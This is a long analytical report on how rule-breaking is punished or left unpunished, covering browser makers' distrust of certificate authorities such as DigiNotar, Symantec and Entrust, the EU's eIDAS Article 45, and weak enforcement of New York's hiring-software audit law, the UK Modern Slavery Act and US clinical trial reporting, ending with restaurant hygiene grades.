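Google first stopped trusting the certificates Symantec issued before June 2016, because Symantec could have issued some that no outsider ever saw. Google could trust certificates from the following 18 months for longer, because they should all have been in the logs.

Seven intermediate CAs belonging to Apple and one belonging to Google, all under Symantec's roots, were exempt from the final stage. *Mozilla’s Plan for Symantec Roots* (Markham, 2017) argued that the companies ran these CAs independently, that nobody had questioned their operations, and that a year was not enough time for them to move. Firefox would therefore need special code to keep accepting these CAs while rejecting almost everything else under three of the roots. Google made a similar exception in Chrome. The reasoning was sound, but Apple and Google, which both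 benefited, also made browsers.

DigiCert completed the purchase on October 31, 2017. It then had to replace Symantec's systems and verify all the customers again. It offered free replacement certificates and contacted customers with millions of emails and calls. Some customers still could not switch. Rowley's *DigiCert-Symantec Root Transition Information* describes systems that accepted only one particular Symantec root, and others whose update tools could not install a new intermediate certificate. Most of these systems apparently did not need certificates that browsers trusted, so DigiCert let the customers keep using the old ones for a while.

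A month before Chrome 70, between 1% and 2% of the million most popular sites still used certificates that it would reject, according to *Majority of Companies Prepared for Upcoming Chrome 70 Distrust of Symantec-Issued TLS* (Rowley, 2018). Search Security's *Mozilla delays distrust of Symantec TLS certificates, Google doesn't* (2018) put the number at about 13,000 websites in October. Their owners had had more than a year's notice, but Mozilla's *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust* suggests that some had not heard of the plan despite DigiCert's efforts, and that others were waiting for the last possible day.

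Mozilla postponed its final stage. Google went ahead, but it turned the block on for a small share of Chrome 70 users first and extended it to everyone over several weeks. That way, website owners who had ignored the emails would start to hear from some blocked visitors before the block reached all Chrome 70 users.

### Why one took days and the other more than a year

| | DigiNotar | Symantec |
|---|---|---|
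| Who exposed it | A Gmail user in Iran, after a warning from Chrome | In 2015, Google and others through CT logs; in 2017, a post on Mozilla's public list |
| Who decided | Each browser maker for itself, with the Dutch government influencing the timing | Google and Mozilla after public discussion, with Google setting the main dates |
| Time to sanction | 1 day to the first removal of roots; 6 days until Google rejected all its CAs | From the 2017 post, 15 months until Chrome rejected the oldest certificates and 21 months until the last stage began |
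| Collateral damage | Disrupted government services and a rushed replacement of certificates | Customers had to replace their certificates; about 13,000 popular sites had not done so days before the deadline |
| Outcome | Bankruptcy | Sale of the certificate business to DigiCert |

Size was clearly one reason for the difference. Most internet users never visited a site with a DigiNotar certificate, so browsers could reject the CA without most people noticing. Removing Symantec suddenly would have shown warnings to a large share of web users.

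Delay was also more dangerous with DigiNotar than with Symantec. Attackers were using DigiNotar's false Google certificate against hundreds of thousands of people, and nobody knew what other certificates they held, so each day that browsers kept trusting DigiNotar exposed more users. Google had found years of poor supervision at Symantec but had not reported an attack, and public certificate logs let outsiders see much of what the company had issued since 2016.

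DigiNotar was both smaller and more dangerous than Symantec, so comparing the two companies cannot show how much each factor mattered. Events within each case are more informative. Microsoft blocked DigiNotar later in the Netherlands than elsewhere because the Dutch depended more on its certificates, although the danger was the same and the Dutch government had itself declared them untrustworthy.

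Google had also removed a Symantec root quickly when little depended on it. In December 2015, Symantec decided to stop following the industry's rules for one old root and asked Google to distrust it. Sleevi (2015) announced in *Proactive measures in digital certificate security* that Google would do so over the following weeks. Symantec believed that none of its website customers would notice the removal.

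The threat to Symantec was credible despite the long schedule, because customers knew that certificates from its old systems would stop working in Chrome, and they could buy from a competitor at any time. Symantec completed the sale to DigiCert 96 days after Google published its final plan, before Chrome had rejected any certificates under it.

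## When do browsers hesitate, and who can overrule them?

Browser makers can remove any certificate authority (CA), but websites and their visitors suffer most of the immediate harm. The more websites a CA serves, the more harm its removal does. A CA could become so large that its managers no longer take the threat of removal seriously.

Comodo, which stayed in browsers after its break-in in 2011, is a possible example. Unlike DigiNotar, it reported the problem at once, but it also had many more customers, so it is unclear whether honesty or size saved it. *Changes to Root CA hierarchies and trust status*, published by the company under its present name, Sectigo, gives April 2026 as the expected removal date for one Comodo root and April 2027 for another. Both are being removed under general rules on the age and purpose of roots, not because of the break-in.

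### How date-based distrust works

Symantec's removal was difficult partly because certificates lasted so long. *How to distrust a CA without any certificate errors* (2025) explains that until 2018 a certificate could be valid for up to five years, and the public logs held only some of those in use. Browser makers therefore had to reject certificates that websites were already using. Since 2020 no new certificate has lasted more than 398 days, and the main browsers now require logging. These changes made it practical for browser makers to set a cut-off date and keep accepting certificates issued before it.

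Suppose a shop gets a certificate the day before the cut-off. It still works for its full term of 200 days, the current maximum. When the shop renews, it has to go to a competitor, because the CA has presumably stopped selling certificates that browsers reject. Even an owner who missed the announcement finds out then, and no customer has seen a warning. Once the last old certificate has expired, the browser maker can delete the root without breaking any website.

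A browser maker can also set the cut-off in the past. If hackers broke into a CA on May 10 and the CA noticed on May 20, the browser maker could choose May 9. Older certificates would keep working, but the browser would reject any issued since the break-in. This requires knowing when the break-in happened, which investigators may need weeks to establish.

Google used the method in 2024 against GLOBALTRUST, an Austrian CA. The Chrome Root Program's *[INFORMATIONAL] Upcoming change for GLOBALTRUST 2020 in the Chrome Root Store* set the cut-off at June 30 and described the mechanism as a new Chrome feature. By March 2025, neither this removal nor the later one of Entrust had caused unexpected warnings for users, according to *How to distrust a CA without any certificate errors*.

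Lower collateral damage makes the threat more credible, which raises the chance, in the deterrence condition, that someone acts once a violation is exposed. But the CA can keep selling certificates until the cut-off, and users still rely on those it has already issued. The method therefore works better for a careless CA than for one whose certificates attackers are already using.

### Entrust: a six-year record

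In *Entrust in Trouble*, Ristić (2024) called Entrust one of the oldest certificate authorities and traced its persistent problems to 2020. A few hours after the article appeared on June 27, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates.

Mozilla had already asked Entrust for a report by June 7 that would explain its recent failures, compare its conduct with the promises it made after similarly serious incidents in 2020, and propose a way to regain trust. Mozilla also invited its public mailing list to evaluate the report. After its first report was criticized, Entrust wrote a second. Wilson (2024), in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS*, found that the new commitments were not meaningfully different from the ones Entrust had broken.

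Google gave its grounds in Dickson (2024), in *[INFORMATIONAL] Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, which lists nine kinds of "concerning behaviors" with examples of each. Entrust had broken the industry's rules, in some cases wilfully. It had filed late and incomplete incident reports, failed to find the causes of its mistakes, and often blamed others for them. Dickson wrote that a record of more than six years showed that the behaviour was systemic.

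Entrust lost its place largely because it answered badly for its own failures. Google did not accuse it of letting attackers obtain false certificates, as had happened in the DigiNotar case, where hundreds of thousands of people were attacked. Entrust's chief executive, Todd Wilkinson, told customers that the events had "no security implications", according to Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*. By then, browser makers expected certificate authorities to account for their failures and would enforce that obligation.

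Browsers kept trusting Entrust for about four years after its promises of 2020, even though its failures were public. Public exposure alone was not enough to get the company removed. Browser makers may have wanted to give it a fair chance to improve, or they may have feared the disruption that would follow.

Each browser maker set its own cut-off. Google first chose October 31, 2024, then moved the date to November 11 to fit a Chrome release. Mozilla chose November 30, and DigiCert, a competing CA, reported that Apple chose November 15. Mike Shaver objected on Mozilla's mailing list that different dates could mislead a website owner who tested in only one browser.

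Entrust stayed partly in the market by arranging to check applicants for another CA, SSL.com. Mozilla supported the arrangement, noting that SSL.com would verify control of domains, issue and revoke the certificates, and take responsibility for any incidents.

Many programs other than browsers use Mozilla's root list in formats that cannot record a cut-off date. Ayer (2024), in *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended*, found that most of the prominent ones would keep accepting new Entrust certificates, while some would reject even the old ones. Firefox relied on the issue date written in the certificate, which a dishonest CA could falsify. Because Firefox did not then require certificates to be logged, Ayer thought nobody was likely to discover a backdated one. Mozilla now requires logging in desktop Firefox, which makes backdating much harder to hide.

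### Chunghwa Telecom, Netlock and a case from 2026

Google acted on a shorter record in 2025. On May 30, the Chrome Root Program's *[INFORMATIONAL] Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025) announced a July 31 cut-off for two CAs, Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. It cited "patterns of concerning behavior observed over the past year" but, unlike Dickson's message on Entrust, did not list them. It also warned that Google could speed up the removal or add restrictions if the CAs broke its rules before then.

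The Spanish CA Firmaprofesional lost its place in 2026 for breaking a single technical rule, but it had plenty of warning. According to the company's own incident report, *Firmaprofesional* (clopez, 2026), Google sent the company a draft of the rule in November 2024. The company confirmed in March 2025 and February 2026 that it intended to comply, but it did not answer Google's May 2025 request for a progress report. The rule took effect for existing roots on June 15, 2026, and Google announced the sanction 25 days later. By the end of August, Firmaprofesional had moved its new website certificates to DigiCert's platform, leaving 948 old ones to expire.

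| CA | Google's notice | Cut-off | Days between | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrust | June 27, 2024 | November 11, 2024 | 137 | More than six years of failures and broken promises |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock | May 30, 2025 | July 31, 2025 | 62 | A year of "concerning behavior" |
| Firmaprofesional | July 10, 2026 | September 30, 2026 | 82 | Breach of one rule, announced long before |

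Google seems to hesitate less than it did, though these few cases differ too much to prove a trend. None of these CAs had nearly as large a share of the web as Symantec once had. If a browser maker set a cut-off for a CA of that size, competitors would have to replace a large part of the web's certificates within a few months. Automatic renewal would help, but nobody has tested the method on that scale.

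The Firmaprofesional case also raised doubts about whether a mild sanction is enough. The company planned to leave the offending certificates in place until its root was removed, because revoking them immediately would have interrupted other services. A commenter on the public report objected that this was "allowing the violation to time out", and asked Google whether a CA that accepted removal still had to fix the breach and whether it could later reapply with a clean record.

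### Rule-maker, prosecutor and judge

Google writes the rules for Chrome's root store, monitors compliance, decides what counts as a violation and imposes the penalties. It also runs its own certificate authority (CA), which competes with the CAs Google judges. Even large CAs have to adapt to Google's rules. From September 15, 2027, Google will allow each CA at most two active roots for website certificates, so DigiCert planned to switch all its brands to newer roots by default on November 12, 2026.

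CAs and their allies object to browsers having so much private power. European Signature Dialog (2023), a group of European certificate companies, argued that browsers should not "act unilaterally and impose their own policy preferences" against EU rules. The group's members would gain if browsers had less power, but their complaint does not depend on their motives. In an ordinary legal system, a company facing the loss of its business could expect an independent judge, which Google's policy does not guarantee.

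Defenders point first to the public record. Anyone could read Entrust's incident reports and judge whether Google's description was fair. New applicants also go through a public discussion, where CCADB links to the CA's entire incident history. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025) describes the removals of Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock as another case of CAs failing to learn from earlier cases. But public evidence restrains Google only by making an unfair decision embarrassing, and it restrains Google less when a notice refers to a pattern without listing the incidents, as the 2025 notice did.

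Defenders also point out that Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla run separate root programmes. Mozilla examined Entrust's reports itself and reached the same conclusion as Google, which makes it unlikely that Google acted on a private grudge. But Mozilla could not have saved Entrust by disagreeing, because Google's decision alone is enough to end most of a CA's website certificate business. So although separate programmes make it harder for a bad CA to survive, they do little to protect one that Google removes by mistake.

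### Article 45 of the EU's eIDAS regulation

The European Union limited browser makers' discretion in 2024, when it revised eIDAS, its regulation on electronic identification and trust services. Article 45 covers qualified website authentication certificates (QWACs), which link a website to the verified person or company behind it. Providers on an EU country's official trusted list issue these certificates.

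Browsers must recognise QWACs, support them and display their identity data in a user-friendly way. Small browser companies are exempt for their first five years. Article 45 also bars mandatory requirements for QWACs beyond those in the regulation. On its face, this would stop a browser maker from demanding more of the providers that issue QWACs, such as public incident reports.

Article 45a forbids browser makers to take measures contrary to these duties, with one exception. They may take precautionary measures when they have "substantiated concerns" about a security breach or the loss of integrity of an identified certificate or set of certificates. The procedure then runs as follows:

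1. The browser maker notifies the Commission, the national supervisory body, the certificate's holder and its issuer in writing, and describes what it has done.
2. The supervisory body investigates.
3. If the investigation does not lead to the withdrawal of the certificate's qualified status, the supervisory body must ask the browser maker to end its measures.

Security researchers objected to the text before its adoption because they feared that a government controlling a trusted CA could intercept traffic across the EU. By November 8, 2023, 504 scientists and researchers from 39 countries had signed an open letter, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *EU Rules for Digital Identities and Trust Services Face Backlash* (2023). They warned that one member state's mistake or deliberate abuse would affect citizens of all the others. The Record reported that they wanted the law to make clear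 that it would not interfere with decisions about which keys and certificates secure web traffic. An industry letter from Mozilla (2023) and others added that browsers might have to recognise CAs that root programmes had refused to admit.

The Commission answered that browsers must recognise QWACs only for the purpose of displaying the website owner's identity. Its statement, printed with the European Parliament's *European Digital Identity Framework* (2024), says that the duty does not restrict browsers' own security policies or govern how they set up encrypted connections. On this reading, a browser could show the owner's identity from a QWAC but refuse to use the certificate to secure the connection. A recital in the regulation's preamble supports the Commission by preserving browser makers' freedom over web security, domain authentication and encryption. But recitals only help to interpret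 a law and cannot override its articles, and Article 45a contains no such general freedom.

Later technical work has moved towards the Commission's position. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025) repeats the recital's assurance and allows a QWAC to stand alone or be bound to another certificate. If a website uses a QWAC as its ordinary certificate, the issuer must still meet the root programmes' rules, according to Feisty Duck's *QWAC Technical Details Emerge*. Mozilla has begun to comply by adding an identity display to its mobile browser Firefox Focus, according to keeler's *qwacs ui for focus*.

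The new standards apply from January 6, 2027, so the exception in Article 45a remains largely untested. Its wording fits a break-in like DigiNotar's much better than a record like Entrust's, where the main complaints were late reports and broken promises. Google did use the exception's phrase, "loss of integrity", in its notices on GLOBALTRUST and on Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, but a supervisory body might not accept that a pattern of poor conduct qualifies. In that case, it would have to ask Google to resume recognising the provider's QWACs. The Commission reads the law as still allowing Google to refuse to use them for encryption, while critics think it would also protect an unreliable CA's power to vouch for websites, which browser makers took from Entrust.

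## Which disclosure laws exposed violations and then enforced almost nothing?

Browser makers punish careless certificate authorities partly because bad certificates endanger their own users, but the officials who enforce disclosure laws seldom have such a stake. Researchers and auditors have examined violations and enforcement under three of these laws: New York City's rules on hiring software, the United Kingdom's rules on modern slavery statements, and the US requirement to publish the results of clinical trials. Their counts range from 17 possible violations in New York to 2,487 late or missing trial reports in the US. During the periods they studied, they found few enforcement actions in New York and no penalties under the other two laws.

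### New York City's audits of hiring software

Many employers use software to score or rank job applicants, and a tool that learned from past hiring decisions can repeat their biases. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* regulates these "automated employment decision tools". It took effect in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, calls it the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

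DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes three duties the law places on an employer that uses an AI hiring tool. The employer must hire an independent auditor each year to test the tool for differences by sex, race and ethnicity, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell applicants that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can seek penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but job seekers cannot sue under it.

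The auditor's main result is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool passes 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination that deserves investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that reports a ratio of 0.5 has complied with it, though other discrimination laws still apply.

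In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers then checked what the students had found, wrote to the employers, and counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants in total. Only 11 employers had published both.

Those numbers do not show that any employer broke the law, because nobody outside the companies knew which of the 391 used a tool that the law covers. If only 18 did, all of them had posted their audits, but if 180 did, 90% had failed to. The researchers call this "null compliance," meaning that the public cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation or lawful.

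An employer's silence could have several explanations. The employer may not use such a tool, may not have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have an audit and be withholding it. It may also have sent its notices by email or post, or published everything on a page that is hard to find. Only some of these would break the law.

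The city's definition of a covered tool makes the problem worse. The law applies if the employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. So two employers can use identical software and have different duties, depending on how much weight their recruiters give the score, and each employer judges that for itself. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

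Employers with bad results also have good reason not to publish them. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. One employer in the city had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, and the researchers could not find out why.

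Withholding a bad audit can be cheaper for an employer than publishing it. The maximum daily fine adds up to $547,500 over a year, while a published ratio of 0.7 gives a federal regulator or a rejected applicant evidence for a discrimination case that may cost the employer much more.

### What the State Comptroller found

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. The department relied mainly on complaints, so the auditors tested the complaint process by calling the city's 311 hotline. According to DLA Piper, 75% of their test calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had allegedly broken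 the law.

The department examined 32 companies and found one problem. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the companies' audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and the public posting. All 32 companies had already published an audit, so neither review covered employers that had published nothing.

Timko and Schmidt report that enforcement actions were rare and that the department did not follow up to see whether employers had fixed the problem. Neither their summary nor DLA Piper's mentions a fine.

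Mayuga (2025), the commissioner at the time, explained the limited enforcement to the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*. She said her department had no expertise in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She added that it had received few complaints and would continue its "education-first approach".

Sources disagree about whether the law also restricted the department. The Cornell researchers wrote that it gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the state auditors concluded that the department could look for violations without waiting for a complaint. The department's reply supports the auditors, because it attributed its reliance on complaints to a lack of resources. The department also said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations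 in full and one in part. It refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up ways of finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the auditors had found.

Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became the department's commissioner early in 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), written in November, advises companies to inventory their hiring tools before the department asks. Levine has stressed enforcing existing laws on AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The city also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026* (City of New York, 2026), which requires a study of how such tools affect employees. Fines under Local Law 144 now seem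 more likely, but in August, Cunningham and Witt's (2026) review of the field for employers still gave the Comptroller's finding of "significant enforcement gaps" as its news from New York.

### Section 54 of the UK Modern Slavery Act

The UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 relies on publicity to keep forced labour out of supply chains. Section 54 requires any business with a turnover of £36 million or more to publish an annual statement of what it is doing about slavery in its operations and among its suppliers. According to the University of Nottingham's *Agriculture and Modern Slavery Act reporting*, the board must approve the statement, a director must sign it, and the company's homepage must link to it. The content is largely up to the company, which may even comply by stating that it has taken no steps, as a guide by the training company Praxis42 notes.

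New, Smit and colleagues report in *Effectiveness of Section 54 of the Modern Slavery Act* that lawmakers expressly intended the statements to let consumers and civil society organisations hold big businesses to account.

The state's own power is narrow. The Secretary of State, a government minister, can ask the High Court for an injunction ordering a company to publish its statement, and can bring similar proceedings in Scotland. A company that disobeys the order is in contempt of court and faces an unlimited fine, according to FSP's *Modern Slavery Act 2015*. A company that has published nothing for five years therefore risks, at first, only an order to publish and perhaps some legal costs. Companies would have little reason to comply until they were sued, even if the minister sued every offender.

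No minister seems to have sued a company for failing to report under the UK's Modern Slavery Act. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Modern Slavery Act Five Years of Reporting* (2021) drew on 16,000 statements and found that 40% of companies were not complying. It found no injunction against any company for failing to report, and no company excluded from public contracts for that reason. The Centre, a non-profit, credits the Act with raising awareness and encouraging a group of leading companies to do more, but it saw no significant improvement in the policies, practice or performance of the vast majority.

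The government confirmed in a written answer, republished by Parallel Parliament, that the injunction power "has not been used to date". In January 2021 the Foreign Secretary announced that companies would face financial penalties for failing to publish. In a later answer, also on Parallel Parliament, the government explained that the penalties needed primary legislation, which it would introduce "when parliamentary time allows".

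The Modern Slavery Act turned ten in 2025 without those penalties, and DWF's *Modern slavery nearly a decade on* quotes an appeal to ministers for "robust new legislation as a matter of urgency". In a guide still online in June 2026, *ESG quick guide UK Modern Slavery Act 2015 modern slavery statements*, the law firm Linklaters lists an injunction as the sanction for not publishing a statement and says it knows of no case in which a minister has used one.

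Null compliance cannot explain this, because a company's turnover normally appears in its accounts and anyone can check whether its homepage links to a statement. But for years no public official kept a list. According to *UK Modern Slavery Act missed opportunities and urgent lessons*, the Centre built and ran the only public collection of statements. The government opened its own registry in early 2021, partly to monitor compliance, but companies still do not have to use it.

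### US clinical trial results

A drug company that runs ten trials and publishes only the four that went well misleads doctors, even if all four reports are honest. The US Congress addressed this in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. The Act requires the sponsor of a covered trial, the organisation that starts and controls it, to post the results on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov. The deadline is one year after researchers last measure the trial's main outcome.

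For ten years, people disagreed about which trials the Act covered. Researchers measuring compliance therefore counted some trials that had no duty to report, just as a count of New York employers that disclosed nothing would include some that use no hiring software. A detailed rule that took effect in 2017 settled this by tying coverage to particular entries in the registry. Sponsors must keep those entries accurate and are held to what they entered, even if it was wrong. Outsiders could then identify nearly every violation from the registry.

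DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, did so for every trial they could identify as due under the new rule. They left out any trial whose status depended on confidential information, and any that had permission to report late. On September 16, 2019, the remaining trials stood as follows:

| Results | Trials | Share |
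|---|---|---|
| Submitted on time | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Submitted late | 964 | 22.9% |
| Not submitted | 1,523 | 36.2% |
| All trials due | 4,209 | 100% |

The sponsors of 2,487 trials had therefore broken the law. Companies reported on time more often than universities and other non-industry sponsors, and sponsors with many registered trials did so much more often than those with few. Trials sponsored by the US government were the least likely to be reported on time, at 31.4%. The share of trials reported on time had not improved since July 2018.

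The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 for each day of delay. At the inflation-adjusted rate of $12,103, a year's delay could cost the sponsor about $4.4 million. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in over $4 billion by September 2019. As far as they knew, the FDA had collected no fines, and they found no public record of any other enforcement action under the rule.

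When they asked the FDA about this, a policy analyst replied in May 2018 that the goal was "voluntary compliance" without legal action. The agency would concentrate on riskier or more important trials, repeat offenders, and sponsors that had also broken other rules for running trials. Under draft guidance issued that September, inspectors would check for missing results during their other work, and a sponsor would receive several notices before any fine.

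The researchers found no sign that the FDA had punished any of 2,487 violations. There is a case for some restraint. Shen and colleagues warn that enforcing disclosure can draw resources away from worse practices. Half of the trials in the study had 57 participants or fewer, and an inspector who pursues a late report on a small trial has less time for an unsafe one. But an agency that puts serious cases first should still punish some of them.

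DeVito and colleagues also run the FDAAA TrialsTracker, a public website that names every overdue trial and its sponsor, and they committed to updating it daily. It gave the FDA a free list of possible violators. The researchers expected compliance to improve only once regulators fined sponsors routinely. That is plausible, but they could not test it with their data because there were no fines to study. Their figures also stop about 20 months after January 2018, when the first trials fell due under the rule. In April 2021 the FDA sent its first formal notice of non-compliance, the step before a fine.

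### Five causes of inaction

These laws went unenforced for five reasons, which overlapped differently in each case:

| Cause | New York hiring audits | UK slavery statements | US trial results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody had a duty to act | Partly: the city named an agency but did not make it search for violations | Yes: a minister could sue but did not have to | Partly: the FDA could fine sponsors but did not have to |
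| The agency waited for complaints | Yes | Not the main problem | No |
| Outsiders could not establish the violation | Yes | Seldom | Seldom, after 2017 |
| The sanction was too small or too drastic | Too small | Too small for a first breach | Possibly too drastic |
| The agency lacked staff or will | Both | Mainly will | Probably will |

*Nobody had a duty to act.* A power to punish usually allows officials to act without requiring them to. The British minister who did not seek an injunction made no decision that anyone could challenge, because no law required the minister to check the statements, open a case or explain why there was none. New York at least made a department responsible for enforcing its law, so the Comptroller could audit the department's enforcement and the department had to answer in writing.

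*The agency waited for complaints.* Complaints work when victims know about the violation, as shoppers do when a parcel never arrives. Rejected applicants usually don't know that software scored their application, let alone how heavily the recruiter weighed the score. New York's department had few complaints and saw no evidence of widespread violations, but most test callers could not get through to it. Fixing the hotline will help only applicants who already suspect a violation.

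*Outsiders could not establish the violation.* This weakness was particular to New York's law, which requires nothing from an employer that believes its software is exempt. The drafting of the other two laws avoids the problem. The American rule ties the duty to facts that the sponsor must record in public. The British law does something similar by accident, because it requires a large company to publish a statement even if it has taken no steps. Critics reasonably dislike letting companies report that they did nothing, but the requirement makes a missing statement a clear breach.

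*The sanction was too small or too drastic.* Deterrence requires the expected sanction to exceed the gain from the violation. In New York the gain includes avoiding a discrimination case, which can easily cost more than the fine. In the UK the first sanction is close to zero. The FDA's fines have the opposite problem, since a small university department could owe millions of dollars for one late report. Officials may hesitate to impose a penalty that seems disproportionate, as browser makers hesitated to block a large certificate authority overnight. But the FDA did not give this as a reason, and it could have started with the large companies on the list.

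*The agency lacked staff or will.* Officials prefer to say that they lack staff, and outsiders can rarely prove otherwise. One test is whether the agency acts when someone else has already identified possible violations. The state auditors gave New York's department at least 17 potential violations, and it declined to investigate them all fully. It had also made little use of the city's technology office, which could have supplied the expertise it lacked. The FDA had a public list of overdue trials that required almost no investigation. Fining a sponsor still takes lawyers and time, but a shortage of staff does not easily explain why the researchers found no fines.

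The FDA's record on food labels suggests that a regulator can also lose interest in finding violations. In 1994 it tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, according to Shen and colleagues. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for labels, both later stopped random testing. From 1998 to 2008 the FDA obtained just two court injunctions over misleading labels, in a market with hundreds of thousands of label claims.

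Fixing one cause of weak enforcement may achieve little while another remains. After American officials spent a decade clarifying which trials had to report, violations could be counted exactly, but the FDA left them unpunished. New York may now have the opposite problem. Its department has a more aggressive commissioner and more staff, but they still cannot tell from a website whether an employer that discloses nothing uses covered software, so they will have to ask. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, which could compel an employer to reveal information that job seekers and students could not see.

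## When has publicity alone changed behaviour?

The laws on hiring audits, slavery statements and trial results may have failed because few of the people who could read the disclosures were about to make a choice that depended on them, rather than because of a lack of fines. Shoppers do not see a retailer's slavery statement at the till, and patients rarely check whether a drug's sponsor reported its last trial on time. If so, better-designed disclosure might work without punishment.

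Three well-known cases support the view that publicity alone can change behaviour: hygiene grades for restaurants in Los Angeles, a national register of toxic pollution in the United States, and an audit of face-analysis software. In each case the published results improved, although a poor result did not by itself lead to a fine and most of the pollution on the register was legal.

### The action cycle

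Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, explain how publication can work without punishment. They describe an "action cycle" with six steps:

1. The government sets up a disclosure system.
2. Companies or other organisations publish new facts about themselves.
3. Users of the information, such as customers, investors or residents, notice the facts and understand them.
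4. Some of those users act differently.
5. The organisation notices that they have done so.
6. It changes its conduct.

The cycle can fail at any step. Users ignore information that is hard to get, takes too long to understand, or arrives after they have decided. The organisation must also care how users respond. A factory may not mind if its neighbours move away, because that does not affect its profits.

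Organisations sometimes act before users do, simply because they expect a response. American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the public saw the first figures, and food companies introduced healthier products well before nutrition labels became compulsory.

Fung and colleagues rated eight American disclosure systems. They judged three highly effective, including the restaurant grades, and three moderately effective, including the pollution register. The two failures were report cards on hospitals and advance notice of factory closures.

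### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county's supervisors voted to make restaurants display their hygiene results. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but from January 16, 1998 they also left a card showing the result for the restaurant to put in its window. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, the 80s a B and the 70s a C, while a lower score appeared as a number. Each of the county's 88 incorporated cities could decide whether to make display compulsory.

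In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) combined inspection results from 1996 to 1998 with tax data on each restaurant's revenue. Inspectors visited at random times, so restaurants still waiting for their first card provided a comparison group for revenue.

Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, changes in a restaurant's hygiene did not measurably affect its revenue. Once display was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% for restaurants with an A and 0.7% for those with a B, and fell by 1% for those with a C. The difference between an A and a B was roughly $13,000 a year for a restaurant with the average annual revenue of about $260,000. Inspection scores rose by 5.3% where display was compulsory and 3.9% where it was voluntary.

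These results fit the deterrence condition well. Inspectors visited about twice a year, so a dirty kitchen was likely to be exposed. Thousands of diners then decided for themselves whether to eat there, so no single official could block the response by doing nothing.

The higher scores do not prove that kitchens became cleaner. After the cards arrived, an unusually large number of restaurants scored exactly 90, and Jin and Leslie thought inspectors were probably overlooking small violations to help restaurants get an A. To check whether hygiene had improved, they examined hospital records and found that admissions for food-related illness had fallen by 20%. According to Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, nearly 30 places around the world adopted restaurant grades after the study was published, and supporters often cited the 20% figure.

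Later research casts doubt on the figure. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added the cases of illness that doctors and laboratories must report. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history struck the south of the state just before the grades began. Contamination at a single large egg ranch seems to have been the main cause, and egg producers responded with testing and vaccination. Illness was therefore already falling across Southern California when Los Angeles introduced its cards. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and about 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

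Ho and colleagues also applied Jin and Leslie's method to the other Southern California counties, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. The method produced much the same "effect" there, although none had changed its grading policy.

In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their original comparison with the rest of California. They acknowledged that the decline was insignificant when Los Angeles was compared only with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles rules might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. That is possible, but it cannot explain why illness was falling in those counties before 1998, and it would be odd for the rules to have a larger effect there than in Los Angeles.

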